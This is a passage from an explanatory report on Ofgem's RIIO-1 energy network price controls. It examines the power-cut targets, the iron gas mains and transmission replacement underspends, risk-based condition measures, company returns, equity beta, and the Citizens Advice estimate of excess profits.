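British Gas made a similar argument when it appealed against the settlement for the ten DNOs outside the fast track. As an energy supplier, it pays the network companies' charges and recovers them from its customers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) rejected its challenge to the power-cut targets in *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), a case brought against Ofgem's governing body.

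British Gas complained that the targets relied on out-of-date data and required annual improvements well below past rates. It also considered the targets for minutes lost lopsided, because companies with a good record benefited when Ofgem compared them with the industry, while those with a poor record got easier targets based partly on their own performance.

The CMA found that performance was too volatile for a firm forecast. In the previous ten years, the annual change in minutes lost had ranged from a 23% fall to a 19% rise. The CMA agreed that companies did not need final targets to write their plans, but it saw advantages in giving them early notice.

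The CMA considered both sides' improvement rates plausible but accepted Ofgem's lower ones because the scheme was the main source of funding for better reliability. On this view, the target should represent what a company would achieve without the scheme, and the rewards should pay for anything better. The CMA also accepted the lopsided targets, because some parts of the networks were easier to compare than others and good performers gave Ofgem a benchmark for the rest.

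British Gas had to show that Ofgem's decision was wrong on one of the grounds set out in law. Proposing another reasonable method was not enough. The ruling therefore established that Ofgem's choices were defensible, which is a lower standard than being the best for customers.

The ruling also covered only ten of the 14 DNOs. British Gas calculated that all 14 would earn more than £250m over eight years if they merely maintained their forecast performance for 2014–15. Ofgem calculated that the ten DNOs in the appeal would pay a net penalty of £19m. The CMA found both calculations broadly accurate. They differed partly because British Gas had included WPD's four DNOs, some of which would earn very large rewards without improving. The CMA left those rewards out because WPD's settlement was not under appeal.

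The ten DNOs did much better than Ofgem's calculation implied. They earned about £100m from the scheme in 2017–18 alone. Either they improved substantially after 2014–15, or the forecasts for that year made their performance look worse than it was. The CMA had to decide before it had any results from the new control.

The CMA did criticise how Ofgem had consulted on the targets. It called the explanation "somewhat opaque" and found that the lack of detailed data made it hard for anyone but the DNOs to take part fully. British Gas received some of the data only during the appeal, under confidentiality rules. So although the number of power cuts was easy to understand, outsiders could not easily tell whether the targets were too generous.

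### Updating the targets

Ofgem had two opportunities to change the targets before 2023. In its 2013 decision, it rejected a rule for resetting them during the control, partly because this would have created two controls in one. Halfway through the eight years, it considered changing the targets and rewards, but decided against it because investors might lose confidence and demand higher returns in future. The companies would probably also have challenged the change.

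CEPA recommended basing future targets on the latest data and, for some outputs, on comparisons between companies. By 2020 Ofgem was proposing "dynamic" targets for RIIO-2, which it could update during a control. The second RIIO control for electricity distribution began in April 2023 and was Ofgem's first chance to set targets using results from RIIO-1. The scheme continues, and Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance* (2025) still includes rules for reporting interruptions. The new control lasts five years, so even with the same two-year gap before it starts, the data behind the final year's target would be seven years old instead of ten.

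Updating the targets more often would reduce the reward for lasting improvements made early in a price control. If Ofgem applied its existing rule for planned interruptions to faults, a company that made a permanent improvement would earn the full reward for two years, two thirds of it in the third year and one third in the fourth. It would earn nothing after that, because the target would fully reflect the improvement. In the example, an improvement of one interruption per 100 customers would earn £450,000 in total, whenever the company made it. Under fixed targets, the same improvement earns £1.2m if the company makes it in the first year of an eight-year control, but only £150,000 before the next reset if it makes it in the last.

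A rolling target would therefore stop companies from earning rewards indefinitely for old improvements, and remove the advantage of making improvements early in a price control. But a company would not make an improvement that cost £800,000, even if customers valued it at £150,000 a year for decades. To encourage such improvements, Ofgem would have to raise the reward rate or pay for some of the investment separately.

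Comparing companies with one another avoids some of these problems, because the target changes with the industry's performance and a company has little influence over it. But networks differ, and a fault on a long rural line may take longer to repair than one in a city for reasons that have nothing to do with management. If every company improved by the same amount, none would earn a reward, so the regulator would need another way to pay for industry-wide improvements.

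## Gas mains and pylons: paying for safety work that is hard to observe

Ofgem could judge the power-cut incentive by counting power cuts. Work that prevents a gas explosion or the failure of a high-voltage cable is much harder to judge, because such failures are rare. A company that puts the work off will probably see no harm for years, and during that time its record will look the same as if it had done the work. RIIO-1 set aside billions of pounds for this kind of work. In two large programmes, replacing iron gas mains and renewing National Grid's transmission equipment, the companies spent far less than Ofgem had allowed.

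### Why companies replace iron gas mains

Iron mains corrode, and some types crack. Gas from a broken main can seep into a nearby building and explode. A national replacement programme began in 2002, under rules set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator. Its aim, according to HSE's *10 year review of the Iron Mains Replacement Programme*, was to decommission all cast iron mains within 30 metres of property over 30 years. HSE counts a main as decommissioned when it no longer carries gas, so a company can thread a plastic pipe through the old iron one and leave the iron in the ground.

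In December 2010 HSE and Ofgem commissioned CEPA to review the programme. CEPA and its engineering partner concluded that pipes up to 8 inches wide posed the greatest risk to the public and that the widest pipes were the least likely to fail. HSE changed its rules from April 2013, when RIIO-1 began for gas. HSE's *Enforcement Policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2013* sorted the pipes near buildings into three tiers.

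| Tier | Diameter | Share of pipes | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 8 inches or less | About 80% | Decommission all of them by the end of 2032 |
| 2 | Between 8 and 18 inches | About 15% | Decommission, repair or reassess those with a risk score above a threshold |
| 3 | 18 inches or more | About 5% | Monitor them, and decommission where their condition or a cost-benefit analysis justifies it |

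The companies gained discretion in every tier. In Tier 1, a company had to take only 20% of its programme's length from the pipes with the highest risk scores and could choose the rest from anywhere in the tier. For Tier 2, each company proposed its own threshold, which HSE reviewed. No company had yet found a suitable alternative to decommissioning these pipes, but HSE expected Ofgem's incentives to encourage one.

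HSE could still check part of the work easily, because each company agreed a length of Tier 1 pipe to decommission and reported its progress every quarter. The companies also had a strong legal reason to do the work. Pipeline operators have an absolute duty to keep their pipes in good repair, and if an iron pipe fails, the operator has a defence only if the pipe was in an approved programme or a third party caused the damage.

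### Allowances based on the old programme

Ofgem had to set eight years of allowances for an approach that no company had yet tried. It estimated unit costs from the companies' past spending and their forecasts for the first two years, and applied these to the amount of work it expected. For Tier 1, it assumed a roughly constant length of mains each year until 2032. It first planned to model Tier 1 costs separately, but the companies objected that they had not recorded costs consistently by tier. Ofgem therefore modelled all the mains together.

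Ofgem set tighter rules for larger pipes. For Tier 2 pipes above the threshold, it paid a set rate for the work completed, so companies that did less work received less money. For the remaining larger pipes, companies had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs. Ofgem initially rejected 87% of the costs these companies submitted, then allowed more after they revised their case.

CEPA found that the allowances reflected the previous, more expensive approach. It accepted that Ofgem might not have been able to defend lower figures at the time. But Ofgem could have included a re-opener, as it did elsewhere in RIIO-1, and reconsidered the allowances once the companies had some experience of the new rules.

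Over the first four years, the companies completed 2% less work and spent about 20% less than expected. They forecast an underspend of nearly £1.4 billion over the whole period, or 19% of the replacement allowance, compared with 12% on the rest of their totex. They would keep 63–64% of the underspend, close to £900m. About £430m would go towards lower gas distribution charges during the price control, a reduction CEPA estimated at about £2 on average. The rest would go in tax.

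Because the companies completed almost all the expected work, most of the underspend must have come from a lower cost per kilometre. The figures imply a fall of about 18%. Some of this was luck, because Ofgem had assumed that labour and material prices for this work would rise 0.6% a year faster than general inflation, but from 2012–13 they fell behind inflation by 0.5% a year. If the companies' own costs followed the price indices, that difference explains roughly three percentage points of the 20% underspend.

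### Cheap pipes first

Costs also depended on which mains companies replaced first. CEPA understood from Ofgem that some companies had started with the narrower mains. Replacing these is cheaper and may remove more risk per pound spent. This could be the right order for safety, but it leaves the more expensive mains for the next price control.

Suppose a company has 200km of pipe to replace over two price controls. Half costs £100,000 per kilometre to replace and half costs £200,000, so the whole job costs £30m. Ofgem assumes an even mix and allows £15m in each control. The company replaces all the cheap pipe first, spends £10m, and keeps 64% of the £5m saving. The table shows what customers pay, ignoring tax and the value of receiving money earlier.

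| | First control | Second control | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company follows the assumed mix | £15.0m | £15.0m | £30.0m |
| Cheap pipe first, and the second allowance covers the expensive pipe in full | £13.2m | £20.0m | £33.2m |
| Cheap pipe first, but the second allowance stays at £15m | £13.2m | £16.8m | £30.0m |

In the second case, the company earns £3.2m just by changing the order of the work. CEPA recommended the approach in the third case, where Ofgem bases the next allowance on the pipes it had assumed the company would replace. The company then overspends in the second price control and loses what it gained in the first. This works only if Ofgem records what it assumed and can tell a change of order from a real reduction in cost.

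CEPA also thought that customers might be paying twice for lower leakage. New pipes leak less than old iron ones, and Ofgem had separate incentives that rewarded companies for losing less gas and reducing emissions. If the leakage targets ignored the improvement the replacement programme would bring anyway, customers would pay for a new pipe and then pay a reward for the gas it saved. CEPA could not find a clear link between the targets and the replacement allowances. It said companies "may have been double-rewarded" but did not estimate the amount.

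### National Grid's ageing equipment

National Grid's electricity transmission business had a large allowance for replacing or refurbishing equipment that was worn out, or that it needed to change for safety or environmental reasons. Separate funding covered connecting new power stations and expanding the network. The company spent £856m (35%) less than its allowance in the first four years. For the full eight years, it forecast an underspend of £1.18 billion (20%), which implies a total allowance of about £5.9 billion and an underspend of only about 9% in the last four years.

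About 70% of the underspend in the first four years came from circuit breakers, control and communications equipment, and underground cables. According to CEPA, Ofgem attributed the underspend to better knowledge of the equipment's condition, changes to the replacement plans, and quicker, cheaper ways of doing the work.

The National Audit Office later published forecasts for each electricity network company's total spending. The transmission companies expected to spend 16% less than their allowances on average, and one of the nine electricity network companies expected to spend 22% less. These percentages cover spending on network expansion and running costs as well as replacement, so they are not comparable with CEPA's 20%.

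Ofgem had examined National Grid's replacement forecast in detail, with help from independent consultants. But the forecast relied on the company's own method of assessing its equipment, and the allowance generally did not commit the company to specific replacements. If National Grid decided that a circuit breaker could last another ten years, it could leave the breaker in place and keep about half of the money for replacing it.

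Ofgem intended to check the condition of the networks at the end of the price control and adjust allowances if a company had done too little. CEPA found that the conditions for recovering an underspend were poorly defined. Ofgem had not used its condition measures to set the allowances, so it had no agreed figure for how much improvement to expect per pound spent. The licence required the companies to develop a common method of measurement, but they had until the end of the control to do so. In March 2018, five years into the eight-year control, Ofgem had still not approved the method for electricity transmission.

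National Grid voluntarily reduced its allowances by about £590m for projects that were not going ahead, which may or may not have been replacement projects. The National Audit Office explained that Ofgem had no specific process for recovering money of this kind. If the company had kept the allowances and spent nothing on the projects, the sharing factor would have returned about half of the money to customers anyway. The voluntary reduction therefore cost shareholders roughly £295m before tax.

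### Turning the condition of equipment into a score

Ofgem's condition measures were called network output measures. Ofgem (2021) described them as a way to monitor and assess the results of companies' network management. They estimated the failures that worn equipment was likely to cause. The electricity distribution companies had used early versions since 2010, and in RIIO-2 Ofgem developed the measures into the Network Asset Risk Metric.

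The basic formula, for one piece of equipment, is:

*risk = probability of failure in a year × cost of the consequences*

The probability of failure depends on factors such as the equipment's age, condition and type. The consequences can include repairs, injuries, environmental damage and lost supply, and the company converts them all into pounds. Where equipment can fail in several ways, the company calculates the risk from each and adds the results. It then adds up the risk for all its equipment. The output is the reduction in risk it achieves through replacement and refurbishment.

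In this simplified example, a replacement cuts the probability of failure by 90%.

| Equipment | Probability of failure | Cost of a failure | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old circuit breaker | 5% | £1m | £50,000 | £5,000 | £45,000 |
| Cable | 1% | £5m | £50,000 | £5,000 | £45,000 |
| Transformer serving a city | 2% | £10m | £200,000 | £20,000 | £180,000 |

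Suppose the company plans to replace the circuit breaker and the cable, so its target is a reduction of £90,000 a year. It then inspects the transformer, finds it in worse condition than expected, and replaces only the transformer instead. That one job achieves twice the target reduction. A regulator that counted completed jobs would record a shortfall, and would discourage the company from acting on what it learned from the inspection.

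But the result depends on the estimated cost of a transformer failure. If the true cost is £4m, replacing the transformer reduces risk by only £72,000, and the company has missed its target. The true cost may be unknown, because a transformer like this may never have failed. The company also supplies most of the information about the transformer's condition.

The score also doesn't show whether the company paid a reasonable price for the work. To judge that, Ofgem needs to compare the reduction in risk with the cost, ideally across several companies using the same method.

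### What a score can show about rare failures

The alternative is to wait for failures and count them, which gives very little information when they are rare. Suppose a well-maintained network has a serious failure once every ten years on average. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, it has a 55% chance of at least one during an eight-year price control. A neglected network with twice the failure rate still has a 20% chance of having none.

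A risk score can at least be tested against less serious events that happen more often. For iron mains, the companies use a model developed by the consultancy DNV. The model multiplies estimates of how often a pipe will fail, how likely the gas is to enter a building, and how likely it is to ignite. Explosions are too rare to test the model's result directly, but the companies record every time they find gas from a main inside a building.

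HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* (2024) made this comparison. Pipes with higher scores had more incidents of gas in buildings, which suggests that the model ranks them well. The results for the whole network were less encouraging. The length of Tier 1 pipe fell from 52,559km in March 2014 to 27,056km in March 2023, excluding one company whose data were not broken down by tier. Total fractures and corrosion failures also fell, but the number per kilometre of remaining pipe rose slightly.

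If the companies had removed the worst pipes first, the remaining ones should have failed less often. The researchers offered two possible explanations for why they had not: the remaining pipes were deteriorating faster than the companies were replacing them, or the companies were not choosing the right pipes to replace. Both could be true. CEPA had found in 2018 that all the gas distribution companies were on track to meet their targets for reducing modelled risk, and that two had already exceeded their targets for the full eight years. Companies could evidently meet those targets without making the remaining network safer per kilometre.

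For Tier 2 pipes, the companies compared each score with a fixed threshold, as if it were an accurate estimate of the chance of a death. The researchers thought the scores were suitable only for comparing one pipe with another. They also found that the calculation divided the risk to an individual among people in several buildings, and ignored the combined risk to someone living near more than one pipe. Both flaws would make the danger to an individual look smaller than it was.

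HSE has since asked the companies to correct these problems. HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031* keeps the three tiers but requires the companies to phase in monitoring of all their remaining iron pipes with more sensitive leak detectors. This should give HSE better evidence of the pipes' condition and make it less dependent on the model.

The same weakness matters more for the electricity companies' measure, because that measure converts risks into pounds and adds them up. A model can correctly rank a transformer as riskier than a circuit breaker and still get the size of the difference wrong. The company would then know which to replace first, but Ofgem could not be sure how much improvement customers had paid for.

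### Settling the measures after RIIO-1

Under Ofgem's rules, a company that reduced risk by more than its target, and could justify doing so, would recover the extra cost plus a reward of up to 2.5% of that cost. A company that fell short without good reason would have to catch up in RIIO-2 without funding, and could pay a penalty of up to 2.5% of the cost it had avoided.

The penalty looks small. Suppose a company with a sharing factor of 50% leaves out £100m of work without good reason. It gains £50m in the first price control. In the second, it does the work with no allowance, and if the usual sharing rule applies to that overspend, it bears £50m and customers pay the rest. The gain and loss cancel out, leaving a penalty of at most £2.5m. But the company receives the £50m first, and at a return of 4% a year, having it two years early is worth about £4m. The company could therefore profit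 by delaying the work. It would lose heavily only if Ofgem made it bear the whole cost of the delayed work.

Ofgem also had to decide which changes in risk to credit to the company. It asked companies to report changes that affected their performance against the targets, including the effects of work done before RIIO-1. Ofgem was still revising its method after the transmission and gas controls ended in March 2021. That June, it decided to wait until companies had submitted their results before setting the "deadband", the margin around a target within which it makes no adjustment (Ofgem, 2021).

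Ofgem published its draft decisions for transmission and gas distribution in *RIIO-1 NOMs Closeout* (2022). It included the measures for electricity distribution in *Decision on the close out adjustments for RIIO-ED1* (2024), a year and a half after that price control had ended. A National Grid manager deciding in 2013 whether to replace a circuit breaker therefore could not have known how Ofgem would treat the decision nine years later. That uncertainty might have made some managers cautious, but they had little guidance about which savings Ofgem would accept.

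### Efficiency or work not done

CEPA thought efficiency was the more likely explanation for the underspends across RIIO-1. Companies had generally improved their outputs while spending less, and all were on track to meet their safety targets or obligations. If they had cut essential work on a large scale, one might expect reliability or safety to have suffered.

This evidence is weaker for replacement than for most other spending. CEPA had only four years of data for gas and transmission, and old equipment can deteriorate for longer than that before it fails. Most of the data came from the companies through Ofgem, and CEPA said it had not independently verified the data. It also did not examine whether the companies' unit costs had fallen over time, which would have tested efficiency more directly.

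The evidence that savings came from efficiency is stronger for gas mains than for National Grid's equipment. The gas companies completed 98% of the expected work, so they cannot have saved 20% simply by replacing fewer pipes. It is unclear how much of the saving came from better methods and how much from falling prices, generous allowances and replacing the cheaper pipes first. Ofgem had no comparable count of completed work for National Grid, and the company's own explanation of its saving includes changes to its replacement plans.

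Leaving out work can be efficient. If an inspection shows that a cable will last another decade, replacing it now would waste money. Better information could also reveal more work, and Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission, a much smaller company, expected to spend 33% more than its replacement allowance. But the companies may also have asked for too much at the start. Ofgem told the National Audit Office that the companies had become more efficient than anyone could have foreseen, but had probably also overstated their likely costs in some areas. The Office recommended that Ofgem investigate by how much.

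Later business plans could help to distinguish between these explanations. If National Grid had only postponed the replacements, it would soon request funding for the same circuit breakers and cables again. If the equipment was still in good condition many years later, the company was right to leave it alone, though the original allowance was too high. Either way, customers would already have paid about half the allowance for work that the company did not do. Partly in response to this problem, Ofgem later used price control deliverables, which return the funding for specified work if a company does not deliver it.

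## What RIIO-1 companies earned, and the dispute over it

In April 2019, all nine electricity network companies forecast that they would earn more than their baseline return over RIIO-1. The forecasts, which the National Audit Office published in January 2020, averaged a return on regulatory equity (RoRE) of 9.2% a year after inflation.

| | Transmission | Distribution | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
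| Baseline return | 7.0% (£3,390m) | 6.1% (£4,200m) | 6.5% (£7,590m) |
| Spending less than the allowance | 1.6% (£800m) | 0.9% (£580m) | 1.2% (£1,380m) |
| Beating other targets | 0.7% (£320m) | 2.1% (£1,440m) | 1.5% (£1,750m) |
| Total | 9.3% (£4,510m) | 9.1% (£6,220m) | 9.2% (£10,720m) |

(The amounts are eight-year totals in 2018–19 prices. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

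Transmission companies beat their baseline returns mostly by underspending, while distribution companies did so mostly through output rewards, especially for limiting power cuts. This split is imprecise because a company that spends more on reliability reduces its underspend and increases its rewards. Baseline returns made up 71% of total returns, so an error in the baseline could cost customers more than a badly set target.

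Ofgem had expected returns to range from about 2.5% to 10.5%, with only the best companies near the top. The middle of that range, 6.5%, was the same as the average baseline, and the average forecast was about two thirds of the way from there to the top. For comparison, Ofgem estimated that companies listed on the London stock market return 5.25% to 5.75% on average. Investors usually accept less than this from network companies, which have no competitors and more certain revenues.

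### How the forecasts held

The table shows later figures for each company. "Operational return", which the National Audit Office measured, is the baseline plus gains or losses on spending and outputs. The last column adds gains or losses on debt and tax.

| Company | Spending compared with allowance | Operational return | Return including debt and tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| National Grid (transmission) | −25% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
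| Scottish Power Transmission | −7% | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission | −8% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Electricity North West | −8% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| National Grid (distribution, formerly WPD) | −2% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| UK Power Networks | −10% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Northern Powergrid | 0% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Scottish & Southern Electricity Networks | +3% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SP Energy Networks | +3% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

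The transmission figures come from Ofgem's *RIIO-ET1 Performance Summary 2020-21*, which covers the whole price control period. The distribution returns come from Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 Network Performance Summary 2021-22* (2023) and include a forecast for the final year. The final distribution spending figures come from Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Electricity Distribution Summary Annual Report* (2025), for which returns are in a separate data file.

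Transmission companies earned an average operational return of about 9.4%, close to the 9.3% they had expected. Distribution companies averaged about 8.4%, below the 9.1% expected. Both averages are weighted by the companies' allowances. High operational returns were common, but two of the six distribution groups earned little more than the 6.0% baseline.

Debt and tax changed the ranking. SP Energy Networks had the lowest operational return in distribution but the second-highest return overall, because it gained 3.9 percentage points from debt and tax, while Electricity North West lost 0.9 points. Ofgem bases the debt allowance on market interest rates, so a company that borrows more cheaply keeps the difference, whether or not it runs its network well.

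In 2020 the National Audit Office found that these gains and losses roughly cancelled out across the industry. Later in the distribution control, they no longer did. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 Network Performance Summary 2020-21* (2022) put returns at 6.4% to 9.5%, and a year later the range was 8.3% to 11.2%. High inflation is the most likely cause. The RAV rises with prices but fixed-rate debt does not, so inflation increases the shareholders' part of the RAV.

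Distribution companies spent 2.8% less in total than their allowance, close to the 3% forecast. They spent 27% less than expected on expanding their networks, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. They also spent 14% less on other investment, mainly replacing equipment. But they overspent by 11% on operating the networks and by 12% on engineering support.

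The transmission companies spent £3.8 billion (20%) less than their allowances, compared with a forecast of 16%. Corrections due at the end of the price control would reduce the underspend to about 17%. The allowances had already fallen to reflect lower demand for new connections. Ofgem had expected National Grid to connect 33.7 gigawatts of new power stations, but it connected 12, so its allowance fell automatically under a rule that ties funding to the number of connections.

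No comparable rule covered most of National Grid's ageing equipment, on which the company had earlier forecast a 20% underspend. By the end of the price control, Ofgem calculated an underspend of £2.5 billion, or 40% (National Grid calculated £2.2 billion). The company attributed this partly to transformers deteriorating more slowly than predicted and to new ways of extending the life of its equipment. The final figure makes it less likely that the original allowance was a good estimate of the work needed.

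Gas results also varied. National Gas, which runs the gas transmission network, overspent its £2,988m allowance by £252m, or 8%. Wales & West Utilities, a gas distributor, reported an operational return of 13.8% and a return after debt costs of 8.5% in its *2020/2021 RFPR commentary*. Those figures use the company's actual debt, so they aren't directly comparable with Ofgem's electricity figures, which assume a standard proportion of debt.

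### Why the baseline was too high

Nobody can observe the minimum return that shareholders will accept, so regulators estimate it with a formula:

*required return = risk-free rate + equity beta × (total market return − risk-free rate)*

The risk-free rate is the return on a very safe investment, such as a government bond. The total market return is what investors expect from the stock market as a whole. The market premium is the difference between the two. Equity beta measures a company's risk relative to the market. A company with a beta of 1 is as risky as the average listed company, and a lower beta means that shareholders should accept a lower return.

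Ofgem used a beta of 0.95 for electricity transmission and set the baseline at 7.0%. If the risk-free rate is 2%, for illustration, these figures imply a market premium of about 5.3 percentage points. Lowering beta to 0.75 then gives:

*2% + 0.75 × 5.3% ≈ 5.9%*

The baseline falls by about 1.1 points. With a risk-free rate of 1% or 3%, the reduction would be about 1.3 or 0.8 points.

The National Audit Office used this method to estimate what Ofgem's choice had cost customers. It replaced the RIIO-1 betas with 0.75, the value Ofgem was proposing for transmission in RIIO-2, and left the other inputs unchanged. For distribution companies, it raised the value to 0.84 because Ofgem had assumed they would have more debt, which makes their shares riskier. It estimated that customers would have paid at least £800m less over RIIO-1 with these betas.

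A rough check gives a similar answer. The baseline payments in the first table imply that transmission shareholders financed about £6 billion of the RAV on average. A reduction of 1.1 points on that amount is worth about £500m over eight years. The smaller reduction for distribution adds nearly £200m. Customers also pay the tax on the companies' return, which would take the total past £800m.

Ofgem had evidence for a lower beta before it set the transmission baseline. A consultant's analysis of market data in 2010 suggested that network companies were much less risky than earlier price controls had assumed. Ofgem doubted the analysis and chose a beta above the consultant's range but consistent with its previous decisions. It argued that RIIO was no less risky for companies than the old system.

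Ofgem also had practical reasons to choose a high figure. It expected heavy investment and didn't want companies to struggle to raise the money. Other regulators considered it good practice to "aim up", because a return that is too low can lead to underinvestment or financial failure, for which customers may eventually pay. Ofgem met the transmission companies individually shortly before its decision, and the baseline was one of the main things they considered in deciding whether to appeal.

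The National Audit Office concluded that Ofgem had given too much weight to consistency and too little to recent evidence. The evidence was available at the time, so the criticism does not rely on hindsight. The £800m figure partly does, because it is based on 0.75, the value Ofgem came to prefer years later. Ofgem set a lower baseline for distribution after receiving further evidence, including a 2014 decision by the Competition Commission on a network company in Northern Ireland.

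### Performance, mistakes and luck

CEPA examined why companies were earning more than the baseline, but did not review the cost of capital, so it could not assess whether the baseline was right. It called its conclusions provisional because it had only four years of data for transmission and gas distribution and two for electricity distribution.

CEPA attributed part of the extra return to better performance and part to Ofgem's mistakes, such as outdated power-cut targets and replacement allowances that were too weakly linked to outputs. The rest came from favourable events outside the companies' control.

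The clearest example of luck was that labour and materials cost less than Ofgem had assumed. CEPA estimated how much this added to annual returns in the first four years:

- 0.8 percentage points for National Grid's electricity transmission business
- 0.7 points for the gas distribution companies
- 0.4 points for National Grid's gas transmission business

If the effect had continued for all eight years, it would account for nearly a third of the 2.5 points by which National Grid's electricity business beat its baseline. Some gas distribution companies also earned rewards partly because customers used less gas than Ofgem had forecast. The Scottish transmission companies had allowances for projects that depended on new power stations, and gained when developers delayed or cancelled them.

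Companies should sometimes have bad luck too. If input prices had risen faster than expected, they would have borne part of the extra cost. But CEPA thought that mistakes would tend to favour the companies, because they know more than Ofgem about their costs. Ofgem also has reason to lean towards higher allowances, since one that is too low could make a network unsafe, while one that is too high only makes it more expensive.

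Ofgem told the National Audit Office that regulated companies in general tend to beat their targets. The appeals process may contribute to this, because a regulator that sets a demanding target without strong evidence could lose on appeal, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

The output incentives in transmission were one-sided in practice. Over eight years, the three companies earned net rewards of about £180m. Scottish Hydro Electric missed its target five times for leaks of sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, but its cumulative penalty was only £0.44m. Scottish Power was the only other company with a net penalty on any incentive, losing £0.12m over connection offers. Good performance could explain some of the rewards, but the companies faced little risk of a serious loss.

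CEPA therefore doubted that Ofgem could achieve the high risk and high reward it had intended. Ofgem offered high rewards, but its caution removed much of the risk. RIIO-1 also had no general rule for returning excess profits to customers if the settlement was too generous. CEPA recommended that future controls offer companies both less risk and a lower potential return.

### The cost of fixing terms for eight years

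Eight-year controls made these errors more expensive. If the £800m baseline error cost customers the same amount each year, about £300m of it fell in the three years added to the usual five-year term. A review after five years would have given Ofgem a chance to correct the error, though it might not have corrected all of it.

Some stakeholders had warned about this in 2010 and suggested linking the allowed cost of equity to market rates, with annual updates. Ofgem did this for debt but not for equity. It later calculated that doing it for equity would have saved customers £0.2 billion, or £0.8 billion if combined with the lower beta it preferred for RIIO-2. Ofgem also noted that the rule would have increased bills if rates had risen.

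The eight-year term was supposed to encourage companies to plan further ahead and invest in innovation. In 2018 CEPA had some anecdotes from companies about how they had responded, but considered the evidence too limited to draw a conclusion. Ofgem later concluded there was no evidence that the term had led to longer-term thinking. This does not prove that it had no effect, because every network company moved to eight years and there was no comparable group on a five-year control. But the longer term had visible drawbacks, and Ofgem could not identify a benefit that offset them.

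Ofgem also feared that investors would demand higher returns if it changed the distribution companies' targets and rewards partway through the price control, so in 2018 it decided not to. The National Audit Office accepted that this could happen but found little evidence of how large the effect would be. Few regulators had significantly changed a price control partway through, so Ofgem relied heavily on its own judgement and what stakeholders told it.

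How long customers would benefit from a cut in companies' rewards depends on how much more return investors would then demand. If Ofgem had halved the distribution companies' power-cut rewards for four years, customers would have saved about £276m, assuming rewards otherwise stayed at the 2017–18 level of £138m a year. The electricity networks are worth about £40 billion. If investors had responded by demanding an extra 0.1 percentage points of return across that whole value, customers would have paid £40m more each year, cancelling the saving in about seven years. With an extra 0.02 points, this would have taken about 35 years.

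Ofgem's decision was therefore defensible, but Ofgem could not show that it was good value for customers. The National Audit Office recommended that Ofgem improve its evidence on how investors react. It also advised Ofgem to decide in advance, and tell investors, how far returns would have to exceed expectations before it reopened a price control. Investors who know the conditions beforehand have less reason to see a change as a broken promise.

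### The £7.5 billion estimate

Citizens Advice, the charity with a legal duty to represent energy consumers, made the best-known criticism of the returns in July 2017. It estimated that customers would pay £7.5 billion in unjustified profits over the eight-year gas and electricity price controls. Utility Week reported that the companies expected to earn about £25 billion for their investors and creditors, so by Citizens Advice's estimate about 30% of that was unjustified.

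Citizens Advice's *Energy networks making £7.5bn in unjustified profit over 8 years* describes the method. Researchers combined Ofgem's financial models with its annual reports, inflation data and government bond returns. They then changed five inputs to reflect market conditions and Ofgem's stated aims: the risk-free rate, the equity beta, the debt allowance, the spending allowance and other incentives. The total has three parts:

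| Reason for the excess | Estimated cost |
|---|---:|
| Ofgem overestimated the risk to investors | £3.0bn |
| Ofgem overestimated interest rates and government bond returns | £3.4bn |
| Incentives rewarded inflated forecasts of staff and material costs | £1.1bn |

About 85% of the estimate therefore concerns the cost of capital, which CEPA did not examine. CEPA's finding that companies had performed well is weak evidence against that part of the estimate, because a company can perform well and still receive too high a baseline return.

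Citizens Advice based its £3 billion figure on evidence that network companies are about 60% as risky as the average company (a beta of 0.6). That assumption explains much of the difference from the National Audit Office's £800m. In the rough calculation above, using a beta of 0.6 for all the electricity companies would more than double the saving before tax, from about £700m to £1.8 billion. The Citizens Advice figure also includes gas.

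The right beta is uncertain even with good market data. Analysts measure how a company's shares move with the market, and regulators then adjust the result for how much debt they assume the company has. In a later paper, Citizens Advice noted that research for the UK's regulators had cast doubt on this adjustment, and suggested that Ofgem consider using the unadjusted figure. It also suggested examining whether the long-run effects on companies' incentives might outweigh the immediate reduction in bills.

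The £3.4 billion is harder to compare with other estimates because it appears to include the cost of debt as well as equity. The effect of lower bond returns on the cost of equity also depends on whether the expected return from the whole stock market changes. If the risk-free rate falls by one percentage point and the expected market return stays the same, the equity risk premium rises by one point, and a company with a beta of 0.95 needs a return only 0.05 points lower. If the market return also falls by one point, the premium is unchanged and the company's required return falls by the full point. Different assumptions about the market return could explain part of the gap between Citizens Advice's £3.4 billion and the £0.2 billion Ofgem calculated for updating the cost of equity.

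Citizens Advice's *Energy Consumers’ Missing Billions* estimates that Ofgem's decisions cost consumers between £3.5 billion and £11.1 billion, with a middle estimate of £7.5 billion. Because the high figure is about three times the low one, the study is better evidence that the decisions favoured the companies than of how much they cost. The National Audit Office, which used a narrower method and examined only the electricity companies, also concluded that the decisions favoured the companies.

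Citizens Advice also compared the networks' 19% profit margin with the 4% earned by the largest energy suppliers. The comparison is weak evidence of excess profit, because networks own expensive equipment and have to pay the shareholders who finance it, whereas suppliers mainly buy and resell energy. A network would need a higher margin even if its shareholders earned only the minimum return they would accept.

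### The companies' reply

The companies disputed both the method and the conclusion. Their trade body, the Energy Networks Association, said it made no sense for Citizens Advice to call long-term forecasting impossible and then forecast excess profits up to 2023 (quoted in AOL's *Ofgem price forecasts cost energy customers £7.5bn, says Citizens Advice*, 2017). The association later called the method hypothetical at best in *Why we don't agree with Citizens Advice*.

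Later in 2017, Citizens Advice's *Energy network Western Power Distribution to make £340m more in profits* raised the profit forecast for electricity distribution by £273m and lowered the forecasts for the other three sectors. But Citizens Advice mainly criticised inputs that Ofgem had already set, and it could do that without knowing the companies' final profits.

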